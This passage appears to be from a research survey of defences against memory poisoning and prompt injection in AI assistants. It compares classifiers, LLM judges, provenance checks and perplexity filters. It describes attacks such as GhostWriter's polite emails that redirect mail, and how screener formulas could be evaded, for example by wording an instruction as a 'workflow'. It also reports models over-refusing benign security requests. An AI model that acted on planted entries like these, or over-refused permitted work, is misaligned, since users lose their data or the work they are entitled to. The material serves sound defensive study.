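| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked to look for injections | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

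PromptGuard caught 97.1% of attacks, but it also flagged nearly every input that contained a trigger word. LlamaGuard3 raised almost no false alarms but missed most attacks. ProtectAIv2, a popular open classifier, labeled "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" an injection, and Li and Liu found that its attention was overwhelmingly on the word "ignore".

Their remedy first runs every token in the model's vocabulary through the trained classifier on its own. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the classifier flags reveals a bias. GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged words, and the classifier is retrained from scratch with these sentences added to its training data. This cut false alarms on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. The remedy may also explain why PIGuard, before retraining,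 raised the fewest false alarms in the memory test.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) gives stronger evidence that single words cause the alarms. Inserting one trigger word into harmless text raised refusals by 40–50%, both in prompt classifiers and in language models trained to resist injection, while matched control words had no such effect. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested models with such training on 61 harmless samples. StruQ refused 70–71% of them, including an instruction to override a program's default timeout. SecAlign refused at most 6.7% of ordinary texts with trigger words, but 45–65% of those about security, which an assistant for a system administrator would routinely handle.

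Recent general-purpose safety classifiers do better on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.54% of those with three, while Granite's rate rose from 1.77% to 10.62%. LlamaGuard3's result shows that a low rate by itself can mislead. NotInject may also be too easy. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) argues that no remedy in earlier work has been proven on harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. Legal documents could also cause problems. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that a tagger like CommandSans might mistake the "shall" of a contract for a command, but nobody has tested this, and Das and colleagues saw no significant loss on their own benchmarks.

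### Commands that the user wants

Fixing the vocabulary problem would still leave a harder one. "Always reply in metric" is a lasting command addressed to an AI. Those are the features of a strong-signal attack, but they also make the entry worth storing. Saved procedures are almost entirely commands. If a screener rejected every command, the assistant could store facts about its user but couldn't learn how the user wants anything done.

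*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured the problem on actual memory lists. The researchers added 24 legitimate entries, divided equally among the user's standing rules, the assistant's reminders to itself and formatting preferences. At a threshold of 0.5, their classifier flagged all 24, with scores from 0.61 to 0.96. Twelve paraphrased attack instructions scored from 0.96 to 0.99, so a much higher threshold would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. However, the margin is thin, the sample is small, and the attack is unusually conspicuous because it tells the assistant to pass the text on to other assistants. A revised check flagged only four of the 24 legitimate entries, all of them data-handling chores, such as archiving chat logs every week, which do resemble instructions to steal data.

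Storing only statements, so that "always reply in metric" becomes "user prefers metric", doesn't solve this problem, because a harmful instruction can also be stored as a statement, such as "user prefers skipping 2FA". Conversion can even help the attacker, since it gives a conspicuous command the same form as an honest preference.

An entry written in the past tense can also be unsafe. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a file describes a successful software setup in which someone fetched the configuration from a web address that an attacker controls. The file contains no instruction, but the assistant stores it as experience and fetches from that address the next time it does a similar setup.

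A false fact can count as poisoning even if its only effect is a wrong answer. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) gives the example of a planted memory that a user has 15 Spotify playlists, when the real number is 20. Nothing in the wording distinguishes it from a true memory, so a screener would need to know the right number already. The classifier in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had the same difficulty, giving scores of only 0.02 to 0.09 in four of five cases when it received the false belief from an attack without the accompanying instructions.

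*When Agents Remember Too Much* provides the clearest comparison of wording. It presents the GhostWriter attack, whose entries changed assistants' behavior about 60% of the time. The researchers wrote each of 16 attack scenarios twice, once bluntly and once politely. In one scenario, the blunt email orders the assistant to copy an outside address on all client correspondence. The polite email introduces the person at that address as a new colleague who handles records and asks the reader to keep her in the loop. The attacker receives the same documents if the assistant complies with either email.

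| Detector | Blunt versions caught | Polite versions caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini | 85% | 6% |
| DataFilter | 0% | 0% |

PromptArmor's 6% is about one scenario in 16. The polite email still contains a request, so grammar doesn't explain the difference. The researchers noticed that the model tended to report an injection when the text used authoritative language. They didn't report the false alarm rate for this comparison, so the 85% is hard to judge by itself.

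Das and colleagues found a rarer form of the same weakness when they invited experts to attack CommandSans. Only one of 360 submissions succeeded, by presenting its instruction as a third party's compliance rules. They take the low number as a sign that attacks without explicit instructions are hard to carry out, which may be true when the attacker needs an immediate action, such as sending an email. But memory poisoning only requires the assistant to save a sentence, and HERMES saved most of the plausible false facts it read.

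### Six entries and three better tests

If detecting instructions is the wrong test, a screener could instead check whether an instruction agrees with what the user wants. *AlignSentinel* (2026) does this for prompt injection by sorting text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the assigned task, instructions that agree with it, and text without instructions. A live task provides a reference for this comparison, but a new preference often has none. For example, the user may never have mentioned units of measurement before.

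Other evidence is available, however. The six entries below are illustrations, some adapted from the attacks and memories above.

| Entry | Where it came from | Form | What it would change | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reply in metric (wanted) | The user, in chat | Command | Format of answers | Every conversation |
| Confirm the total before ordering (wanted) | The user, in chat | Command | Spending, by adding a check | Every purchase |
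| Send my invoices to my accountant (wanted) | The user, in chat | Command | Recipients | One kind of document |
| User prefers skipping 2FA (planted) | A web page | Statement | Login security, by removing a check | Every login |
| A colleague at an outside firm receives copies of client proposals (planted) | An email from outside | Statement | Recipients | Every proposal |
| The user has 15 Spotify playlists (planted) | Text that imitates a past chat | Statement | One answer | One question |

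A screener that refused commands and stored statements would get all six wrong.

Asking who supplied the entry works much better. The first three came from the user, and the 2FA and proposal entries came from strangers. The test is especially useful for entries presented as descriptions of the user. A preference should trace back to something the user typed, and the user never typed a request to skip 2FA. The test works only if the extracted note keeps a record of its source. The playlist entry is written to look like a conversation, so a screener that guesses the source from the format would accept it as the user's own. A screener that checks the software's log would avoid this error.

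The source of a proposed entry isn't enough to decide whether to store it, because a useful assistant learns a lot from people other than the user. For example, it may learn from an email that a colleague has a new phone number or that a client has moved a meeting. A rule that allowed only the user's own words to be stored would exclude this information. It would also let through anything the user pasted into the chat from elsewhere.

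An entry's likely effect helps to decide which outside information needs more care. Entries about tone, format or units can do little damage, while entries about money, credentials or recipients can do a lot. It also matters whether an entry adds a safeguard, such as confirming a total, or removes one, such as skipping 2FA, though a crude filter for money or security would hold both. Recipients are harder to judge because the accountant and the supposed colleague would both receive business documents at an outside address, but only the accountant should. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a filter that checked whether a message's recipient was external and failed on legitimate outside mail.

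How widely an entry applies is a poor test by itself, because the harmless metric preference applies more widely than anything else in the table. But it does affect how much harm a mistake would do. Instead of storing an entry as proposed or refusing it, the screener can also narrow its scope. For example, an email about one client doesn't justify a rule about all clients, so the system could store the new contact for that client alone, if the contact turns out to be real.

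A workable combination would store low-impact entries from any source, store high-impact entries that the user typed, and hold high-impact entries from anyone else until the user confirms them. On the six examples, it would store all three wanted entries, hold the 2FA and proposal entries, and wrongly store the false playlist count. That error would do little harm, but a false medicine dose would do far more, so the effect test has to cover facts as well as instructions. Six hand-picked entries can't provide an error rate, and the tests work only if a program or model judges source and effect correctly.

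Existing designs include parts of this. AM-Sentry, the defense in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, scores an entry's source and type, among other things. *MemSentry* (2026) sorts proposed memories into accept, review and quarantine, and its 1,000 test entries include 300 security-sensitive operations that belong in review. With a review category, the screener can send the accountant entry there if the system no longer has a record of its source.

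A user's confirmation in ordinary chat could approve the wrong thing, because some attacks in Dash and colleagues' benchmark are triggered when the user says "yes" or "ok" to something else. It would be safer for the software to show the exact entry and its source in a separate window and accept only an answer given there.

Each step of a procedure needs the same tests. A saved routine for preparing a report might contain eleven steps from the user's work and one web address from a page the assistant read. The routine as a whole would look like the user's, so the screener needs a record of where each step came from to hold back the address and store the rest.

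## Asking a language model to judge each proposed entry

A screener has to understand an entry's text to decide who supplied it and what it would change. A keyword rule can't detect that a request to keep a new colleague in the loop adds a recipient to confidential email. A language model often can, so many designs use an LLM judge, a model that scores or classifies each candidate entry before the system stores it. PromptArmor is an LLM judge that checks only whether the text contains an injection. Designers of memory systems have tried asking judges other questions. Results vary so much with the question, the model and the evidence supplied that an operator learns very little from knowing only that an LLM checks every entry.

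### What the judge reads

According to *MemPoison*, a write-time check can use the candidate record, the channel it arrived through and the current contents of memory. The query that will later retrieve the entry has not been made yet.

Many judges receive less than that. A judge that reads only the extracted note can assess its wording and likely effect, but cannot check where it came from. Adding the source turn, meaning the message or document behind the note, lets the judge check whether the user asked for the note and whether it matches the original. But this also exposes the judge to everything the attacker wrote, instead of the assistant's short paraphrase. Adding related memories lets the judge detect conflicts, such as a client already having a different address on file. But if those memories include an earlier planted entry, the new one may look consistent with them.

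*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge the candidate records and the task context, but no independent information about the source. The judge assessed how trustworthy each record appeared, whether it tried to override instructions, whether it fitted the task and whether it belonged in long-term memory. Without information about the source, apparent trustworthiness probably depends on tone and plausibility, and a careful attacker can write a record that has both.

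### What the judge returns

The simplest output is yes or no. Pan and colleagues' judge returns a decision, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short reason, and the software stores the entry only if the decision is to admit it and the confidence is at least 0.5. Aegis, the memory software in *Utility Under Attack*, refuses an entry if the judge is at least 80% confident of an attack, and stores it with a flag if the judge is less confident. Aegis calls the judge only when the text comes from an untrusted or unknown source, when it is going into memory that several agents share, or when a simpler rule has already flagged it.

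A judge can instead score several named fields, and ordinary code can combine the scores with a formula. The operator can see which score caused a refusal and adjust a threshold without rewriting the prompt. *MemSentry* relies even less on the model. Its rules quarantine anything from an unverified external source, whatever the text contains. No external attack can get past such a rule as long as the system identifies the source correctly, but the rule also holds a real client's change of address until somebody reviews it.

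### Protecting the judge from the text

The judge is a language model, so an attacker can include instructions aimed at it in a candidate entry. Applying a formula to the judge's scores offers limited protection, because the scores themselves can be wrong. If the same model reads the text and scores how trustworthy its source is, it may give an attacker's email signed with the user's name the score meant for the user.

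Taking an entry's source from records that the attacker can't write is safer. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes a memory system that does this, and the researchers tested it with attacks rewritten to include a forged signature, a forged user request or other misleading cues. Without a defense, the strongest rewrite increased the share of attacks the agent acted on by 7.8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. With SAFE-Mem, that share changed by at most 1.4 points.

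Sending several entries to the judge at once creates another vulnerability. Pan and colleagues put up to four candidates into each call and instruct the judge to assess each one independently. This saves calls, but a hostile candidate could still influence the verdicts on the others in its prompt. Judging untrusted entries one at a time would avoid this problem.

### The GhostWriter attack

*When Agents Remember Too Much* has the most detailed test of judges that decide what an assistant may save. The test uses GhostWriter, the attack whose polite emails PromptArmor mostly missed. The attacker can send the user an email or a calendar invitation but cannot access the assistant's memory or the user's account. The assistant processes incoming messages automatically and saves them in whatever form its memory uses. In one example, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address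 has changed. When the user next asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

The attacks in the 16 scenarios had four kinds of goal: causing wrong answers or actions, disclosing private information, secretly reporting the user's activities to an outsider, and making the agent exceed its authority. The researchers ran each scenario five times on five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS), testing each system with four models: the small Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every agent had first processed a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, so the attack had to compete with legitimate memories, unlike the MINJA attacks on an empty store.

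The agents stored about 98% of the planted messages. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform incoming text before saving it, fell below 100%. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, the agents retrieved the planted memory for the later request about 94% of the time. The attack changed behavior in about 60% of attempts, averaged over all agents and models.

ExpeL had the lowest rates, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. It stores sequences of past actions and treats them as examples, which seems to give a false statement less authority. It was also the agent most vulnerable to ordinary prompt injections taken from AgentDojo, which succeeded 92% of the time. Those injections got into memory about as often as GhostWriter's messages but changed later behavior in at most 16.7% of cases. The researchers attribute the difference to retrieval, because they had worded GhostWriter's messages to resemble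 the requests meant to retrieve them and had not done so for the injections.

The 98% mostly reflects agents that save nearly everything they read. OpenClaw and HERMES, which save more selectively, stored 34% and 67% of the attacks in Dash and colleagues' benchmark. The attacks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that any defense can easily improve on an agent with no admission policy.

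### Judging usefulness alone

Most work on what an agent should remember aims to keep memory small and relevant. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, describe one such system, A-MAC. It gives each candidate m a score

S(m) = w₁ × utility + w₂ × confidence + w₃ × novelty + w₄ × recency + w₅ × type

where every factor lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. A-MAC learns the weights and the threshold from labeled conversations. An LLM rates only the utility, meaning how likely the entry is to help in future. Simple programs compute the rest. Confidence is the greatest word overlap between the candidate and an earlier turn of the conversation, which penalizes facts that the assistant made up. Novelty is 1 minus the similarity to the closest stored memory. Recency halves about every 69 hours, and type favors lasting information, such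 as preferences, over passing moods.

On held-out conversations, A-MAC kept 97.2% of the memories worth keeping, but only 41.7% of what it stored was worth keeping. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates, was 0.583, the highest of the six methods tested. Memory type was the factor that mattered most, and removing it lowered the score to 0.476.

None of the five factors measures danger, and several may favor an attacker. For example, an attacker might plant a note that the user prefers to skip 2FA. If the assistant copied the sentence from an email that counts as part of the conversation, the note overlaps heavily with the conversation. It is also new and recent, and it has the form of a lasting preference. A-MAC can even help a false entry replace a true one. When two memories are very similar but differ in content, it bases the merged entry on the higher-scoring one, and the older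 memory has lost points for age.

In the GhostWriter test, A-MAC admitted 84% of the polite attacks on average. The lowest rate for any combination of agent and model was 54%, with DeepSeek, which tended to rate the planted emails as not very useful. The GhostWriter researchers call the blocking of these attacks incidental because Zhang and colleagues did not design A-MAC to stop them.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* describes a defense called AM-Sentry, which has three admission policies. The loosest, S1, uses a similar but simpler test in which an LLM answers yes or no to whether the information might be useful later. S1 admitted about 97% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini, about 80% with DeepSeek and nearly all of them with Gemini. Llama blocked more attacks, but also many legitimate memories. The question was unlikely to separate attacks from legitimate memories, because an attacker who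 wants the agent to use an entry has every reason to make it useful.

### Four scores and a formula

The S2 policy adds the source and the kind of content. The judge scores four fields:

| Field | Scores suggested to the judge |
|---|---|
| Origin (o) | User 1.0; internal message 0.8; client 0.5; untrusted sender 0.2; unknown 0 |
| Trust (r), the reliability of the information | High 1.0; medium 0.5; low 0 |
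| Type (t) | Instruction 1.0; workflow 0.7; preference 0.5; contact information 0.1; fact 0 |
| Utility (u) | Essential 1.0; moderately useful 0.5; not useful 0 |

Ordinary code then computes a usefulness score U and a vulnerability score V:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

S2 admits the entry only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. The multiplication in V is meant to allow risky content from a good source and harmless content from a bad one, while stopping risky content from a bad source.

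The examples below use the suggested scores. The assignments are illustrations, not outputs from the experiment.

| Candidate entry | t | o | V | r | u | U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own standing instruction | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Stored |
| An untrusted sender's instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Refused |
| The same text, labeled "workflow" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Stored |
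| The same text, labeled "workflow" and only moderately useful | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Refused |
| A client's instruction | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stored |
| An untrusted sender's new address for a colleague | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Stored |

The formula handles the user's instructions correctly. An origin score of 1 makes V zero no matter how strongly an instruction is worded, so S2 does not reject every command, as some screeners do.

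For entries from outsiders, the result depends heavily on the label. A rule to copy an address on all proposals is an instruction if the email demands it, but could be labeled a workflow if the email describes it as the way proposals now go out. The agent would do the same thing in both cases, but the workflow label lowers V from 0.80 to 0.56, just below the limit, so only U can still block the entry. With low trust, U is 0.6u, so a moderately useful entry fails and an essential one passes. GhostWriter's emails concern client contacts and approval procedures, which a judge could easily consider essential to an office assistant.

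The suggested scores allow 25 combinations of type and origin, and V reaches 0.6 in only three: an instruction from an untrusted sender, an instruction from an unknown source, and a workflow from an unknown source. V can't block a preference, contact detail or fact from any source. A changed address never scores above 0.1, even though GhostWriter redirects mail by changing an address in the example above.

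The type scores thus share a weakness with the instruction detectors, since they rank an entry more by its grammatical form than by what it would change. An operator could raise the type score for contact details to 0.8. A new address from an untrusted sender would then have a V of 0.64 and fail, while one from a known client would have a V of 0.40 and pass. But this would also block the phone number of every new contact who writes in, and it would do nothing against a false fact.

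In the tests, S2 reduced storage only modestly. With GPT-5.4-mini, the lowest storage rate for any agent was 71%, and with Gemini the rates ranged from 70% to 84%. DeepSeek's rates were about the same as under S1 and sometimes worse. Llama blocked fewer attacks than under S1 but also fewer legitimate memories.

### A checklist and a second judge

S3 has seven items, each scored from 0 to 1, with high scores meaning safe:

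- s₁, vulnerability: whether the entry could do harm by changing the agent's behavior
- s₂, sensitivity: whether it involves or overrides sensitive data
- s₃, source trust: 1.0 for the user, down to 0 for an untrusted outsider
- s₄, contradiction: whether it conflicts with other memories
- s₅, instruction: whether it informs or directs
- s₆, verifiability: whether anyone could confirm it
- s₇, justification: whether it has a clear future use

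If s₁ is below 0.6, the software rejects the entry immediately. Otherwise it computes

C = (s₂ + s₃) / 2

N = (s₄ + s₅ + s₆ + s₇) / 4

F = 0.6C + 0.4N

and rejects the entry if F is below 0.4. A second LLM judge then receives the seven scores and the metadata about the source, such as the sender, but not the text. It looks for contradictions suggesting that the entry manipulated the first judge. For example, an email from an unknown outsider with a source score of 1.0 should arouse suspicion.

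Suppose the false address involves no sensitive data (s₂ = 1), comes from an untrusted outsider (s₃ = 0), contradicts several memories (s₄ = 0), reads as information (s₅ = 1), can't be verified (s₆ = 0) and has an obvious use (s₇ = 1). Then C and N are both 0.5, so F is also 0.5 and the entry passes despite its source and the contradictions. Only the vulnerability item can stop it, if the judge recognizes that a new address could redirect mail. The researchers don't report how many refusals each item caused, but this arithmetic suggests that the immediate rejection causes most of them.

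That rule could reject the user's own preferences. "Send my invoices to my accountant" also redirects documents, and the software applies the vulnerability test before it uses the source score. Under S2, the same entry passes because it came from the user. The test of ordinary usefulness consisted of emails and calendar invitations, so it is probably a poor measure of how often S3 refuses standing instructions that the user typed.

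Keeping the text away from the second judge is a sensible but limited precaution. If an attacker gets the first judge to produce plausible scores, the second judge has no contradiction to find. The metadata may also include words that the attacker chose, such as a display name. GhostWriter's emails targeted the agent, not the judge, so the experiment doesn't test whether this protection works.

### Results with and without a read-time screen

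S3 reduced the share of attacks stored to 15% on average with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini, but it admitted 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers say had trouble with the strict format. All four models used the same policy, so an operator who runs it on a cheaper model can't assume the same protection.

They also combined each policy with AM-Sentry's retrieval screen, in which an LLM checks fetched memories and discards untrusted directives and anything that contradicts trusted information. S3 with the screen reduced the share of attacks that changed behavior to below 12% on average for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. S1 and S2 performed about equally with the screen, so it made up for much of their permissiveness.

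The screen's contribution to S3 is harder to determine, because the 15% measures storage and the 12% measures changed behavior. Without a defense, about 60% of attempts changed behavior. If stored attacks had changed behavior at that rate, about 9% of attempts would have done so with S3 alone. The two averages therefore don't show that the screen helped S3 on the stronger models. It probably did help with Llama, which stored 77% of the attacks.

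Screening reduced usefulness only slightly. For the A-Mem agent, the researchers compared answers about the simulated week with reference answers. On most models, S3 or the retrieval screen lowered the F1 score for similarity by 0.01 to 0.04. When an LLM graded the answers, S2 sometimes did better than no policy. Llama's answers got worse from S1 onwards, and ExpeL tended to lose more usefulness as the policies became stricter.

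The researchers acknowledge that they chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about AM-Sentry. An attacker who knew the S2 formula would describe a workflow instead of giving an order. Against S3, an attacker would most likely try to make the entry look harmless to the first judge, and the reported 15% doesn't measure how often that would succeed.

### High confidence in poisoned records

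In experiments with health records, Sunil and colleagues tested MINJA-style attacks and then built a defense that uses a guard model's confidence to help give each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1. The guard model first assesses the agent's output for safe code, relevance to the question and agreement with the correct answer. Further checks then adjust the score, including a search for wording that redirects one patient's identity to another. The software stores the entry only if the final score is high enough and no critical check has failed.

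They ran 101 attack queries, using the same model as both agent and guard in each run.

| Model | Candidates | Stored | Malicious entries stored | Trust scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 151 | 82 | 54 | 1.0 for every stored entry; 0.28 to 0.40 for the rest |

GPT-4o-mini let no poison through because it refused all 23 candidates, but the evaluation counted only two of them as attack queries, and the agent finished with an empty memory. Refusing everything would have produced the same result. *MemPoison* includes that policy, called RejectAll, as a control for measuring how much usefulness a defense gives up. The 23 candidates also represent only a small part of the attack, since the guard had probably stopped many queries earlier.

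Gemini stored 82 entries, 54 malicious and 28 harmless, all with a score of 1.0, so no threshold could have separated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would have changed nothing, because no candidate scored between 0.40 and 1.0. The planned check at retrieval, which ranked and filtered memories by trust, would have kept all 54 malicious entries at every lookup, because it relied on the scores given at storage.

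Sunil and colleagues conclude that the defense filtered for confidence rather than security. The model accepted the planted records' plausible reasons for the redirection, such as a claim that a patient's data had moved. The defense even had an advantage that a hospital wouldn't have, since part of the score came from comparing answers with the dataset's correct labels. The researchers propose validating redirections against a trusted database, which would be a better check because it would look up whether the patient's record had really moved.

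### Stronger judges and newer tests

Both models in the health-record study are old by late 2026, and AM-Sentry's results depended strongly on the model. A more capable judge should therefore do better on tasks such as following a checklist or recognizing that a polite request adds a recipient. *Utility Under Attack* has evidence that even small judges can be good at detecting ordinary injections:

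| Judge | Direct injections caught | Injections in tool data caught | NotInject sentences wrongly flagged | Synthetic memory entries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% |

The two judge models raised far fewer false alarms than many trained classifiers on NotInject, the set of harmless sentences with suspicious words. Neither model was better on both kinds of attack, so a single detection rate can make the wrong judge look stronger. The synthetic memory entries came from templates, and real preferences may be harder to judge.

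Aegis combines a judge like these with three stages of simpler checks. The researcher tested this pipeline on 360 false statements written as ordinary conversation, such as one giving the wrong number of playlists, and it refused none of them. The false statements made up only 1.2% of the memories but reduced the accuracy of answers from 85% to 30%. Even a larger model would need evidence from outside the entry to do better. The unfavorable result is more credible because the study comes from the company that develops Aegis.

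Pan and colleagues' benchmark, published in October 2026, is a newer test of a write-time judge, but it used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, as the judge. The agents used stored policies to make workplace decisions, for example in software testing and document handling. An attack counted as successful if a poisoned memory changed a decision that the agent got right both with no memory and with a clean memory.

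| What the attacker changed | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: no judge | With judge | Claude Sonnet 5: no judge | With judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stored policy itself | 31.7% | 30.7% | 20.4% | 18.7% |
| The past records behind the policy, some of them forged | 66.2% | 65.3% | 19.1% | 20.4% |
| Average over all five kinds of attack | 58.8% | 57.5% | 35.2% | 32.3% |

In the DeepSeek runs, the judge intervened on only about 5% of the policies the attacker wrote directly and on none of the clean ones. It raised few false alarms because it rarely intervened at all. The other three kinds of attack change which genuine experiences the agent learns from, or their order, so a judge that checks entries individually has little to detect. On Claude, nearly all the improvement came from the reordering attack, whose success rate fell from 37.1% to 19.2%.

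GPT-5.4-nano's results are much worse than S3's, but the model is only one of several differences. S3 also had information about the source, and the attacks it was tested on were emails from people outside the user's control, whereas Pan and colleagues' judge read plausible work policies with no independent evidence of where they came from. None of these studies runs a small judge and a flagship one on the same entries with the same evidence, so they don't show how much a stronger model helps.

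An agent that runs on a newer model still needs a separate check on what it stores. In *MemoryDojo* (November 2026), Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues planted one instruction in data that an agent read, then followed the agent through later tasks. They used GPT-5.6-Luna for both the agent and its memory software, with no added screener. At least a fragment of the planted text entered memory in about 98% to 99% of runs on four of the five memory systems. On the fifth, Mem0, the rate was 61%. They suggest this may be because an LLM extracts facts before storage and can lose the instruction. When they adapted the wording to each memory system, Mem0's rate rose to 77%. Extraction is therefore a partial screen, but it is meant to select information, and an attacker can write text that it will select.

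SAFE-Mem stores each claim from a document as a record of what the document said, instead of accepting or rejecting the claim, and decides separately whether a later task may act on it. With GPT-5.6-terra, the planted text entered memory in 38% of attack cases, the highest rate of any defense compared, but SAFE-Mem kept it away from tasks that would have acted on it. For the travel page, SAFE-Mem would record that a web page described ABC Travel Support as an official booking provider. The assistant could mention the claim if the user asked about that page, without treating the company as an approved place to book a flight.

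## Flagging text that is statistically unusual

A screener can also measure how predictable an entry's text is to a language model, rather than asking the model to judge the entry. Or it can compare the entry's embedding with those of entries already in the store. Neither test needs examples of past attacks, and both can run before anyone knows which question will fetch the entry. But they only catch poisoned text that is unusual, so they miss much of it.

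### Perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for a text of n tokens. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Predictable text has low perplexity. Some papers leave out the exponential and report log-perplexity, where a value of 5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 148. The screener flags any text whose perplexity is above a threshold, which the operator usually sets from clean text, for instance at the 99th percentile of its perplexity scores.

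The test is well suited to catching passages built by repeatedly swapping single tokens to bring the passage's embedding closer to a target question, or to push the model towards a chosen answer. This procedure does not favor tokens that belong together in a sentence, so the result is often a jumble of loosely related words. *MIRAGE* (2025) reports a median log-perplexity near 5 for one such method, GCG, far above that of harmless documents. The paper's own attack keeps its text fluent while optimizing it, and that text did not stand out on this measure.

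### When the poison is fluent

An attacker can avoid unusual text by having an LLM write the passage. In PoisonedRAG, GPT-4 writes the false claim, and the simpler version of the attack uses the question itself as the question-like part, so both parts are normal text. When Zou and colleagues tried perplexity as a defense, any threshold that caught most of the poisoned passages also flagged a large share of the clean ones.

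The usual summary of such a test is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUCs from Zou and colleagues' experiment as 0.25 on Natural Questions, whose passages come from Wikipedia, and 0.12 on MS-MARCO, a collection of web text. Both are worse than chance because the poisoned passages were usually more predictable than the harmless ones.

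Those two figures need some caution. Zou and colleagues name cl100k_base as the model that computed perplexity, but it is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, used the small model GPT-2 on PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions passages and got an AUC of 0.773, so the poison looked less predictable than clean text. Reversing the test to flag the most predictable text would turn an AUC of 0.12 into 0.88, but the GPT-2 result shows that the right direction isn't known in advance. The reversed test would also flag well-edited documents and most notes that an assistant's own LLM writes.

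The test that scored 0.773 still missed every poisoned passage when Kumar and Sahaym set its threshold at the 99th percentile of clean passages. This can happen when poisoned passages score higher than a typical clean passage but lower than the top 1% of clean ones. Perplexity was also a weak defense against the attack in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), which plants fluent text that makes a system give evasive, empty answers.

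The same test performed well on other data. Kumar and Sahaym used PoisonedRAG's template to generate new poison for a medical collection, and the GPT-2 threshold missed only 6.2% of it, with an AUC of 0.993. An operator therefore can't assume that a perplexity detection rate measured on one set of poison and one collection will hold for another.

### Measuring parts of a passage

An average over a whole passage can hide a short burst of strange text. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, of which 190 have a probability of 0.1 and ten, an optimized fragment, have a probability of 0.0001:

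PPL = exp( (190 × 2.303 + 10 × 9.210) / 200 ) ≈ 14

That is barely above the 10 that the passage would score without the fragment. A window of 20 tokens that contains all ten odd ones gives a very different result:

PPL = exp( (10 × 2.303 + 10 × 9.210) / 20 ) ≈ 316

A window filter flags a passage if any one window scores too high. Because a clean passage contains many windows, a single formula or list of foreign names can cause a false positive.

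RAGuard, the system that Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, uses just two pieces, the first and second halves of the text. In the example above, the half with the fragment would have a perplexity of about 20 and the other half 10. (The two-layer defense in *RAGuard* (2026) is a different system with the same name.)

RAGuard runs when a question arrives. It fetches 15 passages instead of the usual five, so that more clean ones are available, and computes three scores for each:

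- the log-perplexity of the first half minus that of the second
- the higher of the two log-perplexities
- the similarity between the passage and the question

For comparison, it draws 1,000 random texts from the knowledge base. It removes a passage if the difference falls in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the sample's range, or if either of the other scores falls in the highest 2.5%. It then passes the best five of the remaining passages to the model.

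Taken literally, the similarity rule would remove all 15 of the passages closest to the question, because the closest 15 out of millions are all closer to it than 97.5% of random texts. Since Cheng and colleagues report few false alarms, their program presumably works differently. Kumar and Sahaym's version sets its thresholds from clean passages that a search has fetched, which is a fairer comparison.

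Cheng and colleagues tested three filters against PoisonedRAG, with GPT-2 computing perplexity:

| Filter | Natural Questions: poison caught | Harmless flagged | HotpotQA: poison caught | Harmless flagged | MS-MARCO: poison caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 59.3% | 69.7% | 41.3% | 70.4% | 58.4% | 39.6% |
| Perplexity by window | 70.8% | 20.4% | 72.6% | 19.3% | 71.5% | 19.7% |
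| RAGuard | 96.2% | 2.8% | 94.1% | 9.9% | 92.4% | 3.9% |

After RAGuard's filtering, the system answered at least 97% of the targeted questions correctly on all three collections, compared with none when it had no defense.

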